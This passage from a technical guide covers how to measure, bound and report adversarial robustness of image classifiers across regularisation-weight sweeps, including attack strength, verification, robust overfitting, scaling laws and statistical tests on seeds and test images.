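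An experimenter can still sweep the regularisation weight on smoothed classifiers if the attack and the certificate are both applied to g and σ stays fixed. The result then applies to smoothed networks, for which a penalty may help simply by making f more accurate on noisy images. The threat model also matters, because an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image allows a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74, three times the certified distance in this example.

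### When no useful lower bound exists

For many large image classifiers, verification times out or gives a lower bound V too low to be useful. We can then claim only that the robust accuracy R is at most the adversarial accuracy A at each regularisation weight, and that tests of the attack found no fault in it.

Carlini and colleagues propose applying a defence to a network small enough to verify, because a defence that fails at full scale will probably fail on the small network too. For a sweep, the experimenter would train the small network at every weight and measure the attack gap exactly. If the gap grows with the weight, that would be a reason to distrust the full-size network's curve. A constant gap would be weaker evidence in the curve's favour, since masking in TRADES was much rarer on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100, and a small test could miss it. Some tools in the 2026 competition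 also have statistical methods for larger networks, but their guarantees are only probabilistic.

Language models present a more basic difficulty, which is defining what to measure. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that research has moved to problems that are less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate, although progress is slow even on "toy" problems such as small image perturbations. For an image, ε fixes the allowed set and the label decides whether the attack succeeded. Someone attacking a chatbot may be free to rewrite the whole prompt, and a person or another model must judge whether the reply is harmful. Without an agreed set of inputs and an exact test of failure, R has no fixed meaning and a verifier has nothing to bound. An experimenter can make R well defined by restricting the attacker,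 for example to a fixed list of word substitutions, and fixing the rule for judging replies, but any bound then holds only for that restricted attacker.

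## Finding the cause of a confirmed limit

Suppose adversarial accuracy stays near 52% from λ = 3 to λ = 30 under every strengthened attack, and no test reveals a fault in the attack. If the penalty causes this limit, a different penalty will raise accuracy above 52% with the same network and data. If the training run causes it, a different stopping point or learning rate will raise accuracy, and if the model or data causes it, a larger network or more images will. If the task causes it, no classifier can do better.

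The finished runs already contain much of the evidence, so it makes sense to compute a few quantities at every weight before training anything new:

| Result as λ rises along the plateau | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The penalty on training images stops falling | The network or the training run can't reduce it further | Longer training, then a larger network |
| The penalty falls, but adversarial accuracy on training images doesn't rise | The penalty rewards something that doesn't protect the network | A different penalty |
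| Adversarial accuracy rises on training images but not on test images | Overfitting | Earlier checkpoints, then more data |
| Adversarial accuracy meets clean accuracy | Only clean errors remain | More data or a better network |

Several causes can act at once, so these results only suggest where to look. Changing one factor and rerunning part of the sweep is a stronger test.

### Whether the penalty still falls

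The experimenter computes the unweighted penalty P on the same training images at every regularisation weight λ. If P contains an attack, as in TRADES, that attack should be stronger than the one used in training. P could not rise with λ if training minimised the loss exactly, so a rise means that training did not converge at the larger weight.

If P keeps falling but the network becomes no more robust even on its training images, the penalty probably measures the wrong thing. This can happen even in a linear classifier with score w·x. An attacker who can change every feature by ε can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The weight vectors (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) both have Euclidean length 1, so weight decay penalises them equally, but the attacker can lower the second score twice as far. An ℓ1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute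 weights, would be twice as large for the second vector.

Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, calculated how much the choice of penalty matters for linear classifiers trained adversarially on Gaussian data. They compared ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ3 penalties at ε = 0.2, each at its best λ. With few training examples per feature, the ℓ1 penalty gave the lowest robust error. With one example per feature, the best exponent in the penalty moved smoothly from 2 towards 1 as ε grew. In this setting, the highest robust accuracy found by sweeping λ is a limit of the penalty used, and a different penalty can exceed it.

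The result may not carry over to deep networks. In the CIFAR-10 experiments described below, the best checkpoint with an ℓ1 penalty was about two points less robust than the best with ℓ2.

### Whether adversarial accuracy has met clean accuracy

The TRADES penalty targets the boundary error, which is clean accuracy minus adversarial accuracy. When this error reaches zero, a penalty that only makes outputs more stable can't raise adversarial accuracy on the test set any further. To improve it, the model has to classify more unaltered images correctly.

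A plateau can also appear long before the two curves meet. In the CIFAR-10 sweep by Zhang and colleagues, raising the TRADES weight from 4 to 5 added 1.2 points of clean error and removed about 1.5 points of boundary error, so adversarial accuracy barely rose. If the two changes cancel, adversarial accuracy stays flat even though the penalty still has a strong effect, and anything that reduces the added clean error should raise adversarial accuracy. If clean accuracy is flat as well, raising the weight may no longer have much effect, as happens with a mixture of losses once the mixture is almost entirely adversarial loss.

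The boundary error in that sweep was still 31 points at the largest weight, so the network's clean errors alone don't explain the plateau.

### Whether the network has overfitted

Adversarial accuracy on training and test images is comparable only if both are measured with the same attack. If it is 85% on training images and 52% on test images, the network can represent a robust solution for the training images, and the problem is that this robustness doesn't carry over to new ones. If the figures are 54% and 52%, the network is not even robust on its training images, and more data alone is unlikely to help much.

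Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training often produces a large difference between robustness on training images and on test images. After a certain point, further training continues to lower the adversarial loss on training images but raises it on test images, which they call robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, test robustness began to decline shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. Smoother learning-rate schedules made the learning curves smoother but did not prevent the decline.

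The table shows their error rates under PGD as accuracies. They chose the best checkpoints using the test images, so these accuracies are slightly optimistic.

| Dataset and ε | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

On CIFAR-10, robust overfitting did not show in clean accuracy, which rose by half a point while adversarial accuracy fell by eight. Adversarial accuracy also fell with TRADES, from 55.0% to 49.4%. A network with robust overfitting resists the attack on training images but fails on new ones, whereas a stronger attack reveals catastrophic overfitting on the training images themselves.

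Rice and colleagues tested whether heavier penalties on the network's parameters would prevent this overfitting. They tried four penalty weights from 0.000005 to 0.005 for ℓ1 and six from 0.0005 to 5 for ℓ2. Small weights left the overfitting in place. Large weights removed it completely, but the matching training and test curves settled at a worse accuracy. The train–test difference can therefore fall to zero as λ increases while the network becomes less robust, and choosing λ to minimise that difference would give a value that is far too large.

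When training ran to the end, no ℓ1 or ℓ2 weight tested matched early stopping, which keeps an earlier checkpoint chosen on validation images. Early stopping gave 53.1%, against 47.0% for the best ℓ1 weight. The best ℓ2 weight also fell well short of 53.1%, but the paper's figures for it conflict. One table gives its final accuracy as 44.8% and another as 48.6%, and the weight itself appears as both 0.005 and 0.05. The lower accuracy is more likely to be right, because the table with 48.6% also lists a drop of 8.8 points from the best checkpoint's 53.6%, which gives 44.8%.

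Plotting adversarial accuracy against λ for both the last checkpoint and the checkpoint chosen on validation images helps show whether the stopping point causes the limit. If the last-checkpoint curve is flat at 48% and the other is flat at 53%, training too long lowers the apparent limit by at least five points. If both are flat at the same height, the stopping point isn't the cause.

The stopping rule also affects how much improvement can be attributed to a penalty. With early stopping, ordinary adversarial training reached 57.7% under a 20-step attack, slightly above the 56.6% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match nearly all recent improvements to adversarial training. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, disagreed after applying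 early stopping to both methods and using a stronger attack. TRADES then reached 51.9% and adversarial training 50.8%, so the penalty probably helps, but by about one point.

### Changing the network, data and training time

Gowal and colleagues also swept weight decay from 0 to 0.005 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The best value was 0.0005, both with and without extra training images. Without extra images, removing weight decay lowered adversarial accuracy by 5.06 points from the baseline of 50.8%. They expected finer tuning to bring only limited gains, so someone who saw only this sweep might conclude that adversarial training can't exceed about 51%.

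Their other experiments show how far the same method can go when something else changes. The extra images in the last column are 500,000 unlabelled photographs that an ordinary classifier had labelled:

| Setting | CIFAR-10 images only | With extra images |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: 28 layers, width 10 | 50.8% | 58.4% |
| Width 20 | 51.8% | 59.9% |
| 46 layers, width 20 | 53.2% | 61.1% |
| Half as many epochs | 49.9% | 57.4% |
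| Twice as many epochs | 50.2% | 57.0% |

Weight decay is 0.0005 in every row. Extra images added 7.6 points to the baseline, and the larger network added 2.4 points without extra images and 2.7 with them. Ten baseline runs varied by about a quarter of a point, so noise can't explain these gains. Training ran for 200 epochs without extra images and 400 with them. Training for longer or shorter did not help in either column, so the best training time changed with the data.

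A still larger network with smoother activations, trained with TRADES and with its parameters averaged over training, reached 57.2% accuracy under AutoAttack without extra images and 65.9% with them. The limit in the weight-decay sweep therefore came mostly from the model, the data and the training method, and the task allows considerably higher accuracy under attack.

These results also suggest testing each change at both ends of the plateau and at one point inside it, because a change can move the best λ as well as the height of the curve. With three changes, three weights and three seeds, this takes 27 runs. If training longer makes the network worse, the experimenter should check whether it has overfitted before ruling out training time as a cause.

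A change that has no effect is weaker evidence than one that raises the curve, because the experimenter may have made the change badly. Gowal and colleagues collected extra images in order of how confidently a classifier recognised them. Adversarial accuracy rose from 57.3% with 200,000 images to 59.1% with 500,000, then slipped to 58.9% with a million. The later images probably resembled CIFAR-10 less, so the drop doesn't mean that more data had stopped being useful in general. Similarly, Rice and colleagues found that doubling a network's width from 10 to 20 raised the adversarial accuracy of its best checkpoint from 56.8% to 58.2%, but robust overfitting then lowered the wider network's accuracy to 51.2% by the end of training. Comparing the wider network's last checkpoint with the narrower one's best would make width look harmful.

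### How far larger networks and more data might go

In 2024 a much larger experiment tried to predict where this kind of progress would stop. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. They used TRADES with a weight of 5 throughout, and image generators of varying quality. They then fitted formulas called scaling laws to the test losses. For hypothetical synthetic images of perfect quality, one formula is

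```
L = 6.69 / N^0.24  +  9.89 / D^0.23  +  0.48
```

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images and L the TRADES loss on test images under a 40-step PGD attack. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, so the loss approaches 0.48. A straight line fitted to their results converts loss into accuracy:

```
accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L
```

At L = 0.48 this gives 89.8%, which is why the predicted limit is near 90%. A second formula, which treats image quality differently, has a constant of 0.52 and gives 86.8%. With images from PFGM++, one of the best generators tested, the limiting losses are 0.56 and 0.55, or about 84% accuracy. The 90% limit is therefore for perfect images and unlimited compute.

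Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, with 366 million parameters and 500 million training images, had 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack. It is a small test of the formula because it used almost six times the compute of the largest run in the fit. With a correction for image quality, the formula predicts about 73.7% under PGD. They say PGD accuracy tends to be about a point higher than AutoAttack accuracy, so the network's actual PGD accuracy was probably near 74.7%. Rounding in the published constants could account for the difference.

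That prediction is good, but it covers only a short distance. They estimate that human-level performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, around 700 million times as many as their best network used. Predictions that far out depend heavily on the choice of formula. They also fitted a power law, which has no lower limit on the loss. For 10²⁵ operations and PFGM++ images, it predicts a loss of 0.50, while the formulas with a constant predict 0.61 and 0.63. The same straight line converts these losses to accuracies of 88%, 80% and 79%. The power law thus predicts that a finite amount of computing is enough to pass the limit set by the other two formulas.

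The conversion to accuracy is uncertain too. The straight line would give more than 100% accuracy at any loss below 0.34, so it must bend somewhere, and nobody has measured whether it bends before 0.48. Some of the predicted limit could also come from the TRADES weight, which was fixed, so these scaling laws can't show how the limit would change along a sweep over λ.

Later results have not tested the predicted limit near 90%. The April 2026 RobustBench comparison discussed earlier starts from a network with the same 73.71% adversarial accuracy, and *MeanSparse*'s apparent gain over it disappeared under a fitted attack. The comparison is therefore not sound evidence of progress beyond 73.71%.

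### What people see in the attacked images

Bartoldson and colleagues then asked whether a limit below 100% might come from the attacked images themselves. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions of these images and then the originals. They were on average 25% less accurate on the attacked versions, so the difficulty of the original photographs explains only part of their errors on those versions.

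If the other 7,371 images are counted as correct for people too, average human accuracy was 90.46%. The researchers also had GPT-4 label the attacked images, and its accuracy by the same calculation was 85.31%. They classed an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. The remaining 727 images were invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the original class. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network, for example seeing a dog in an altered photograph of a horse.

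Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's accuracy to 79.5% and the human average to 96.5%. Part of the gap between 74% and 100% therefore seems to come from the threat model, which allows changes that alter what people see.

The human figure and the scaling law could both be close to 90% by coincidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The study tested only three people, all from the research team, and they never labelled the 7,371 images that it counts as correct. The attack targeted the network, and one designed to fool people might lower their accuracy further. The scaling law's 90% depends on the choice of formula.

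The invalid images also limit robust accuracy for only some classifiers. A network that agreed with most people on the roughly 280 misleading images would have a true robust accuracy of at most about 97%. If it missed the original class on every one of the 727 invalid images, the limit would be about 93%. But a network could in principle still answer "horse" for an altered horse image that people see as a dog, and the standard definition of robust accuracy would count that as correct.

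### Whether some limits are inherent

Researchers disagree about whether making a model more robust must reduce its accuracy. Vilucchio and colleagues cite Tsipras and colleagues (2019) as observing that training for robustness often lowers accuracy. An invented task shows how this tradeoff could be unavoidable.

Suppose there are two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1. One strong feature equals the label in 95% of cases and its opposite in the rest. A hundred weak features each follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.3 times the label. The sign of their average gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.6 can reverse the sign of the weak features' means, which reduces that rule's accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack, because a shift of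 0.6 can't change the sign of 1 or −1.

No classifier can have a robust accuracy above 95% on this task. The attacker can shift each weak feature by 0.3 so that its distribution is the same for both classes, which leaves only the strong feature to tell them apart. As the regularisation weight increases, a good penalty would make the network rely less on the weak features. Adversarial accuracy would rise to 95%, clean accuracy would fall to 95%, and both would stay there. Larger networks and more data would not raise that plateau.

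Optimal transport, the mathematics of matching one distribution to another at the lowest cost, gives a way to calculate such limits. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) used it to derive lower bounds on robust error. The basic argument needs only pairs of examples. If two examples from different classes lie within 2ε of each other, the point halfway between them is within ε of both. The classifier gives that point one label, so the attacker can break at least one of the two. Now pair off as many examples as possible without using any twice. With two equally common classes,

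```
robust error  ≥  ½ · (share of each class that can be paired off)
```

In the invented task, examples from opposite classes can pair off if their strong features agree, because the weak distributions are only 0.6 apart, less than 2ε = 1.2. The strong feature has the wrong sign for 5% of each class. These examples can pair with members of the other class, so 10% of each class pairs off in total. The robust error is therefore at least 5%, which matches the 95% limit exactly.

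Yang and colleagues reported in 2020 that in real image datasets, images from different classes are more than 2ε apart. The lower bound on adversarial error is then zero, and some function is robust on every image in the dataset. On this view, a plateau at 52% comes from the penalty, the training run, the network or the amount of data, and the experimenter should keep looking for a change that raises it.

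But separation in a dataset does not prove that the classes are separated in general. A function that is robust on every known image may have memorised those images. In the invented task, the chance that two random examples from different classes lie within 1.2 of each other in all hundred weak features is about 10⁻²⁵. A dataset with 30,000 examples of each class contains 900 million pairs from different classes, so it would almost certainly appear perfectly separated, even though no classifier can exceed 95% robust accuracy on new examples.

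Nobody knows whether photographs behave like this. People take some attacked images of horses for dogs, which suggests that some photographs may lie close to a real boundary between classes. To derive an optimal-transport bound from this, a researcher would have to show that enough genuine dog photographs also lie within ε of those altered images to matter. The researcher could estimate this with a model of how real images are distributed, but the bound would then depend on the model.

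A comparison with other networks on the same task matters more than the general dispute to an experimenter whose adversarial accuracy plateaus at 52% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. One network reaches 73.71% under AutoAttack, which is strong evidence, though not proof, that the task allows much more than 52%. On a new dataset with no other networks to compare, the experimenter can search for pairs of examples that are close together but belong to different classes. Finding many would show that part of the limit is inherent, but finding none would leave the question open.

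## Reporting a sweep over several orders of magnitude

If a paper gives only the best weight and its accuracy, readers can't tell whether the curve has a peak or a plateau, or how much the curve depends on the attack. One figure and one table can show both.

### The figure and its caption

The horizontal axis shows λ on a logarithmic scale. Zero has no logarithm, so the runs at λ = 0 go at the left edge, beyond a visible break in the axis. The main panel shows clean accuracy, adversarial accuracy under a common weak attack such as PGD-20, accuracy under the strongest attacks combined, and verified accuracy if a verifier can handle the network. A smaller panel below it shows the penalty on training images, without the factor λ. Every training run is its own point, with a line through the means. Korshunova and colleagues plotted their MNIST results this way, with ten points at each weight,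 so readers can see the spread between seeds.

The weak attack is worth keeping because other papers report it and a widening gap between the two attack curves is a sign that the weak attack is becoming unreliable. The caption should give the full loss as the code computes it, the threat model, the number of test images and seeds, and the settings of each attack. Carlini and colleagues also ask experimenters to explain how they chose those settings. They prefer a short table of different, well-tuned attacks to a long one of nearly identical attacks.

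They also recommend releasing the code and the exact networks behind the results. According to them, the researchers who re-evaluated a set of 2018 defences spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them. For a sweep, the release should include the networks trained at every regularisation weight, not only the best one, so that others can check whether the curve is flat.

### An example with invented numbers

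The table shows an invented sweep on a small CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, with five seeds per weight, evaluated on all 10,000 test images. Accuracies are means in per cent, and the brackets give the lowest and highest run.

| λ | Failed runs | Penalty | Clean | PGD-20 | Strongest attacks | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 5 | 0.90 | 82.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 (0.6–1.3) | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 0 of 5 | 0.61 | 81.2 | 31.0 | 28.4 (27.7–29.2) | 19.7 |
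| 0.3 | 0 of 5 | 0.38 | 80.1 | 44.2 | 42.0 (41.3–42.6) | 36.8 |
| 1 | 0 of 5 | 0.21 | 78.6 | 52.1 | 50.2 (49.6–50.9) | 47.5 |
| 3 | 0 of 5 | 0.11 | 76.9 | 55.6 | 53.6 (53.0–54.2) | 52.4 |
| 10 | 0 of 5 | 0.055 | 74.1 | 55.9 | 53.8 (53.2–54.4) | 53.0 |
| 30 | 0 of 5 | 0.026 | 70.3 | 56.1 | 53.5 (52.9–54.1) | 52.9 |
| 100 | 0 of 5 | 0.012 | 65.2 | 56.0 | 48.1 (44.6–50.9) | 46.0 |
| 300, working runs | 3 of 5 | 0.004 | 58.4 | 55.2 | 45.3 (43.9–46.7) | 43.1 |
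| 300, all runs | 3 of 5 | 0.002 | 29.4 | 28.1 | 24.1 (10.0–46.7) | 23.2 |

Between λ = 0 and λ = 1, the penalty falls and accuracy under both attacks rises, so the sweep starts low enough to show the penalty taking effect. From λ = 3 to λ = 30, accuracy under the strongest attacks varies by at most 0.3 points, and verified accuracy is at most 1.2 points below it. Clean accuracy drops by 6.6 points over the same range, so λ = 3 is the natural choice.

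PGD-20 accuracy is still flat at λ = 100, but the strongest attacks lower accuracy there to 48.1%. The networks at λ = 30 have a verified accuracy of 52.9%, so mean robust accuracy on these images must fall by at least 4.8 points between the two weights. Relying on PGD-20 alone would have extended the plateau to λ = 100, where the defence is worse. Before the plateau, verified accuracy at λ = 3 is 2.2 points higher than accuracy under attack at λ = 1, so robustness must still be rising between those weights.

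### Images and seeds

The number of test images limits how precisely anyone can know the accuracy of one network. For an accuracy p measured on n images, the 95% interval is about

```
p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )
```

At 50% accuracy, this is ±3.1 points on 1,000 images and ±1.0 on 10,000.

Comparing two networks by checking whether these intervals overlap wastes information, because both networks face the same images and tend to fail on the same ones. A paired comparison uses only the images on which they differ. Let b be the number that only the first network classifies correctly under attack and c the number that only the second does. Then

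```
difference     = (c − b) / n
standard error = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n
```

Suppose two networks score 52.0% and 53.2% on the same 10,000 images, where only the first is correct on b = 440 images and only the second is correct on c = 560. The paired 95% interval for the difference is 0.6 to 1.8 points. Treating the two results as independent would give −0.2 to 2.6, which includes zero. McNemar's test, the usual significance test for paired data of this kind, depends only on b and c.

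A paired comparison on images shows that two networks differ, but not that their regularisation weights caused the difference. The two TRADES runs discussed earlier, with the same weight and different seeds, scored 20.3% and 10.4% under AutoAttack. That difference would be highly significant in a paired test on 10,000 images. To compare weights, the experimenter should therefore treat each training run as one observation and compare the averages across runs at each weight.

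Both kinds of variation matter when reporting the accuracy to expect from a new run on new images. If m runs have a standard deviation s, the standard error of their mean is roughly

```
√( s²/m + p(1 − p)/n )
```

With s = 0.5 points, five runs and 10,000 images, this is 0.55 points. Ten times as many runs would lower it only to 0.50, because every run uses the same test images. Much of the error from the images cancels in the difference between two weights, so the seeds usually matter more there. A bootstrap, which draws new samples with replacement from the existing runs and images, can account for both sources of error. Each draw must use the same images at every weight, or the benefit of pairing is lost.

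### Showing that a curve is flat

A significance test that finds no difference between two weights does not show that they give equal adversarial accuracy. Suppose each weight has three runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the larger weight's mean is 0.5 points higher. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.8 to 2.8 points. The difference is not significant, but the larger weight could still be almost three points better.

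An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the difference is at least as large as some margin t, and checks whether the data rule this out. Before looking at the results, the experimenter sets t to the smallest difference that would affect the choice of weight. The two weights count as equivalent at the 5% level if the 90% interval for their difference lies entirely between −t and +t. The interval is 90% because the procedure uses two one-sided tests at 5% each, one against −t and one against +t.

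In the invented sweep, suppose the runs at λ = 3, 10 and 30 all have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. For the strongest attacks, the 90% interval for the change from 3 to 10 is 0.2 ± 0.6, or −0.4 to 0.8, which passes with a margin of 1 point. The number of seeds has a large effect on such a test:

| Seeds per weight | Half-width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 points |
| 5 | 0.59 points |
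| 10 | 0.39 points |

With three seeds, two weights could pass a 1-point margin only if their means differed by less than 0.13 points.

To claim a plateau over several weights, every pair of weights must pass the test. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because a single failed pair is enough to reject the claim. Choosing the range after seeing the curve is a problem, because almost any noisy curve has a flat stretch somewhere. A coarse first sweep can suggest the range, and runs with new seeds can then test it.

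These tests apply only to accuracy under the attacks used. In the invented table, PGD-20 accuracy at λ = 30 and λ = 100 would probably pass an equivalence test, although robust accuracy falls by at least 4.8 points between the two.

### Picking the best weight

Choosing the weight on the test images and then reporting its accuracy on those same images inflates the result. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured this effect for clean accuracy. For each of eight network architectures on CIFAR-10, they repeated a search over 30 random hyperparameter settings 30 times, with new data splits each time. They compared the test accuracy of the setting that scored best on the test images with that of the setting that scored best on separate validation images.

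In 48% of the searches, both rules gave the same accuracy, nearly always because they picked the same setting. On the two image benchmarks, the average inflation was about half the standard deviation between repeats, and the ranking of architectures hardly changed when all of them had the same advantage. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set is often fairly harmless if researchers admit it. But a method tuned on test images still has an advantage over one tuned on validation images.

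Their result may not carry over to a robustness sweep. On a plateau the weights are nearly tied, so which one scores highest depends mostly on noise. If five weights are equally good, each has one run, and runs vary by 0.5 points, the best run will beat the average by about 0.6 points. Part of that gap may be a real advantage of that network, but none of it comes from the weight. Retraining at the chosen weight with new seeds removes this error. As with checkpoints, the attack used for selection should also be strong, or the selection may favour networks that mask their gradients.

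Readers also need to know how much searching led to the result. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge and colleagues (2019) recommend reporting the search bounds, the number of trials, the method for choosing which values to try, the criterion for selecting the best one, and the validation score corresponding to each test score. In a sample of fifty papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% the search bounds.

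The number of trials matters because a method improves with tuning even if nothing else about it changes. Dodge and colleagues estimate the expected best score from n random trials as

```
E[best of n] = Σ over scores v of   v · ( F(v)ⁿ − F(v⁻)ⁿ )
```

F(v) is the share of observed trials that scored v or less, and F(v⁻) is the share that scored less than v. If five random settings of a baseline scored 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52%, the expected best score is 50.0% with one trial, 50.8% with two and 51.6% with five. A new penalty tuned with five trials should therefore beat 51.6%, not 50.0%, before anyone credits the penalty with the gain. In one of their experiments, logistic regression had a higher expected best score than a neural network when both had fewer than ten trials, and a lower one when both had more.

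The formula assumes random, independent trials, so it suits a random search over the learning rate and weight decay at each λ, but not a fixed grid of regularisation weights. The resulting curve flattens as n grows, but only because the estimate cannot exceed the best score observed. This flattening is not evidence of a robustness ceiling, and Dodge and colleagues make no claim about what further trials would find. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) adds confidence bands that hold for the whole curve at once and require no assumption about the distribution of the scores.

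A fixed budget also means that trying more settings leaves fewer seeds for each. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), a study of networks that learn control tasks, found that a search may produce strong settings well before it gives a stable ranking of methods. The same may be true of regularisation penalties. Trying ten more values of λ could produce a slightly better network, but deciding whether λ = 3 and λ = 30 are equivalent takes more seeds at those two values.

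### Runs that collapsed

Large weights often make some runs collapse to a constant prediction. The experimenter should define failure before the sweep as clean accuracy below a threshold, such as 20% on CIFAR-10. A rule based on adversarial accuracy would let the experimenter discard networks simply for being less robust. The figure should show failed runs as hollow points, and the table should give their number and the mean with and without them.

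In the invented sweep, three of the five runs at λ = 300 collapse to 10% accuracy. Excluding them raises the mean under the strongest attacks from 24.1% to 45.3% and makes the fall at the end of the curve gentle instead of steep. The working runs score 55.2% under PGD-20, so a paper that excluded the failures and used only PGD-20 would show a plateau from λ = 3 to λ = 300. Both means are correct, but the one without failures describes what a user gets after discarding collapsed networks, so it should be read with the failure rate. At three failures in five, it takes 2.5 training runs on average to get one working network. With only five runs, though, the 95% interval for the failure rate is 15% to 95%.

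Korshunova and colleagues left collapsed runs, mostly at the heaviest regularisation, out of their CIFAR-10 results. They disclose this in the figure's caption and report that the remaining networks had over 90% clean accuracy, but they don't say how many runs they excluded. The points at the heavily regularised end of the curve therefore describe only the successful runs, which may not be typical if successful training and robustness are related. A count of exclusions at each weight would have let readers judge how much they affect that end of the curve.

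### Two published sweeps

Jin, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion*, add small random noise to a network's parameters during TRADES training. They approximate the effect with extra loss terms, whose weight they call η. Their CIFAR-10 sweep covers a factor of eight. With both extra terms, the results were:

| η | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
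| 0.05 | 83.3% | 54.1% | 48.4% |
| 0.1 | 83.5% | 54.4% | 49.7% |
| 0.2 | 84.1% | 54.9% | 50.3% |
| 0.3 | 84.3% | 54.4% | 48.9% |
| 0.4 | 84.1% | 54.4% | 49.6% |

Jin and colleagues describe the accuracies as mostly rising and then falling, and they chose η = 0.2 as their default from this table. But under AutoAttack, accuracy rises, drops by 1.4 points and rises again. They omit the standard deviations of their three runs because they were "very small", below 0.40 points. If that applies to these AutoAttack figures, the drop is more than four standard errors, and an abrupt fall and recovery over such small steps in η would be odd. The runs may vary more than stated, or gradient masking may affect some of them. It's impossible to tell which from the table, and plotting every seed would have helped.

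The table also has no row for η = 0 and stops while clean accuracy is still above 84%, so readers can't tell where the extra terms begin to matter or where they begin to do harm. The accuracies are the highest reached at any checkpoint, which adds a selection effect. When the paper later compares the η = 0.2 network with another method, it gives 55.13% under PGD-20 and 50.8% under AutoAttack, instead of the 54.91% and 50.3% in the table. A half-point discrepancy is about as large as some of the differences between neighbouring weights.

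Another published sweep has a problem with its attack. *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2019) penalises how much the distribution of a network's internal features changes when the image changes slightly. It plots MNIST accuracy under single-step FGSM (ε = 0.1, ten random starts) against the penalty's weight β. In the multilayer network, adversarial accuracy rises with β and then falls.

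The figures show adversarial accuracy relative to the network with no penalty, which scored only 2.6% in the multilayer case. Pensia and colleagues report in one sentence that PGD gave lower absolute accuracy but an identical relative trend. If "relative" means a ratio, this is weak evidence of robustness. Accuracies of 2.6%, 13% and 26% under FGSM would follow the same relative trend as 0.2%, 1% and 2% under PGD, but the last network would correctly classify only 2% of inputs attacked with PGD. They also acknowledge that stronger attacks defeated the classifier. The sweep is therefore evidence of resistance to simple attacks, as they say, but not of where robust accuracy peaks. A plot of absolute accuracy under PGD at each β would have been more useful.

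### Matching the claim to the evidence

The same sweep can support claims of very different strength. For the invented table, they could read:

| Claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| Upper bound only | On the 10,000 test images, no network in this sweep has a robust accuracy above 54.4% at ε = 2/255. |
| Plateau under the listed attacks | From λ = 3 to 30, mean accuracy under the listed attacks changes by less than 1 point. Robust accuracy may change by more. |
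| Plateau with bounds on both sides | From λ = 3 to 30, mean robust accuracy on these images changes by less than 2 points. |
| Ceiling for the method | With this network, dataset and training procedure, mean robust accuracy does not exceed about 54% at any λ. |

An upper bound on robust accuracy is valid if the perturbations are valid and, for a randomised network, each perturbed input is classified repeatedly. A weak attack only loosens the bound. With PGD-20 alone, for example, the bound would be at least 56.1%.

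Claiming a plateau under the listed attacks requires an equally thorough attack search at every weight, several seeds, and an equivalence test for every pair of weights with a margin fixed in advance. The attack must also have passed the tests for attack failure at each weight. Showing that accuracy changes at weights below and above the plateau also helps, because it rules out the possibility that the penalty has no effect.

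Bounding robust accuracy on both sides requires verified accuracy at every weight in the range. In the invented plateau, mean robust accuracy could rise by at most 1.4 points, from 52.4% at λ = 3 to 53.8% at λ = 10. If verified accuracy also varies by 0.5 points between seeds, the one-sided 95% limit on the rise is just under 2 points, which supports the 2-point claim but would not support a 1-point claim. If the verifier is correct, no stronger attack could overturn the 2-point claim.

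A ceiling also covers regularisation weights that nobody tested, so measurements alone can't prove it. The sweep should run from weights with almost no effect to weights that clearly do harm, on a grid fine enough to make a hidden peak between two weights unlikely. The experimenter should also retune the learning rate and weight decay at several of these weights, since a ceiling found at one learning rate may only hold at that rate. An argument about what the loss tends to at very large weights strengthens the case, as it does for a mixture of clean and adversarial losses. The experimenter needs the lower bounds only to claim that the defence comes close to the ceiling.
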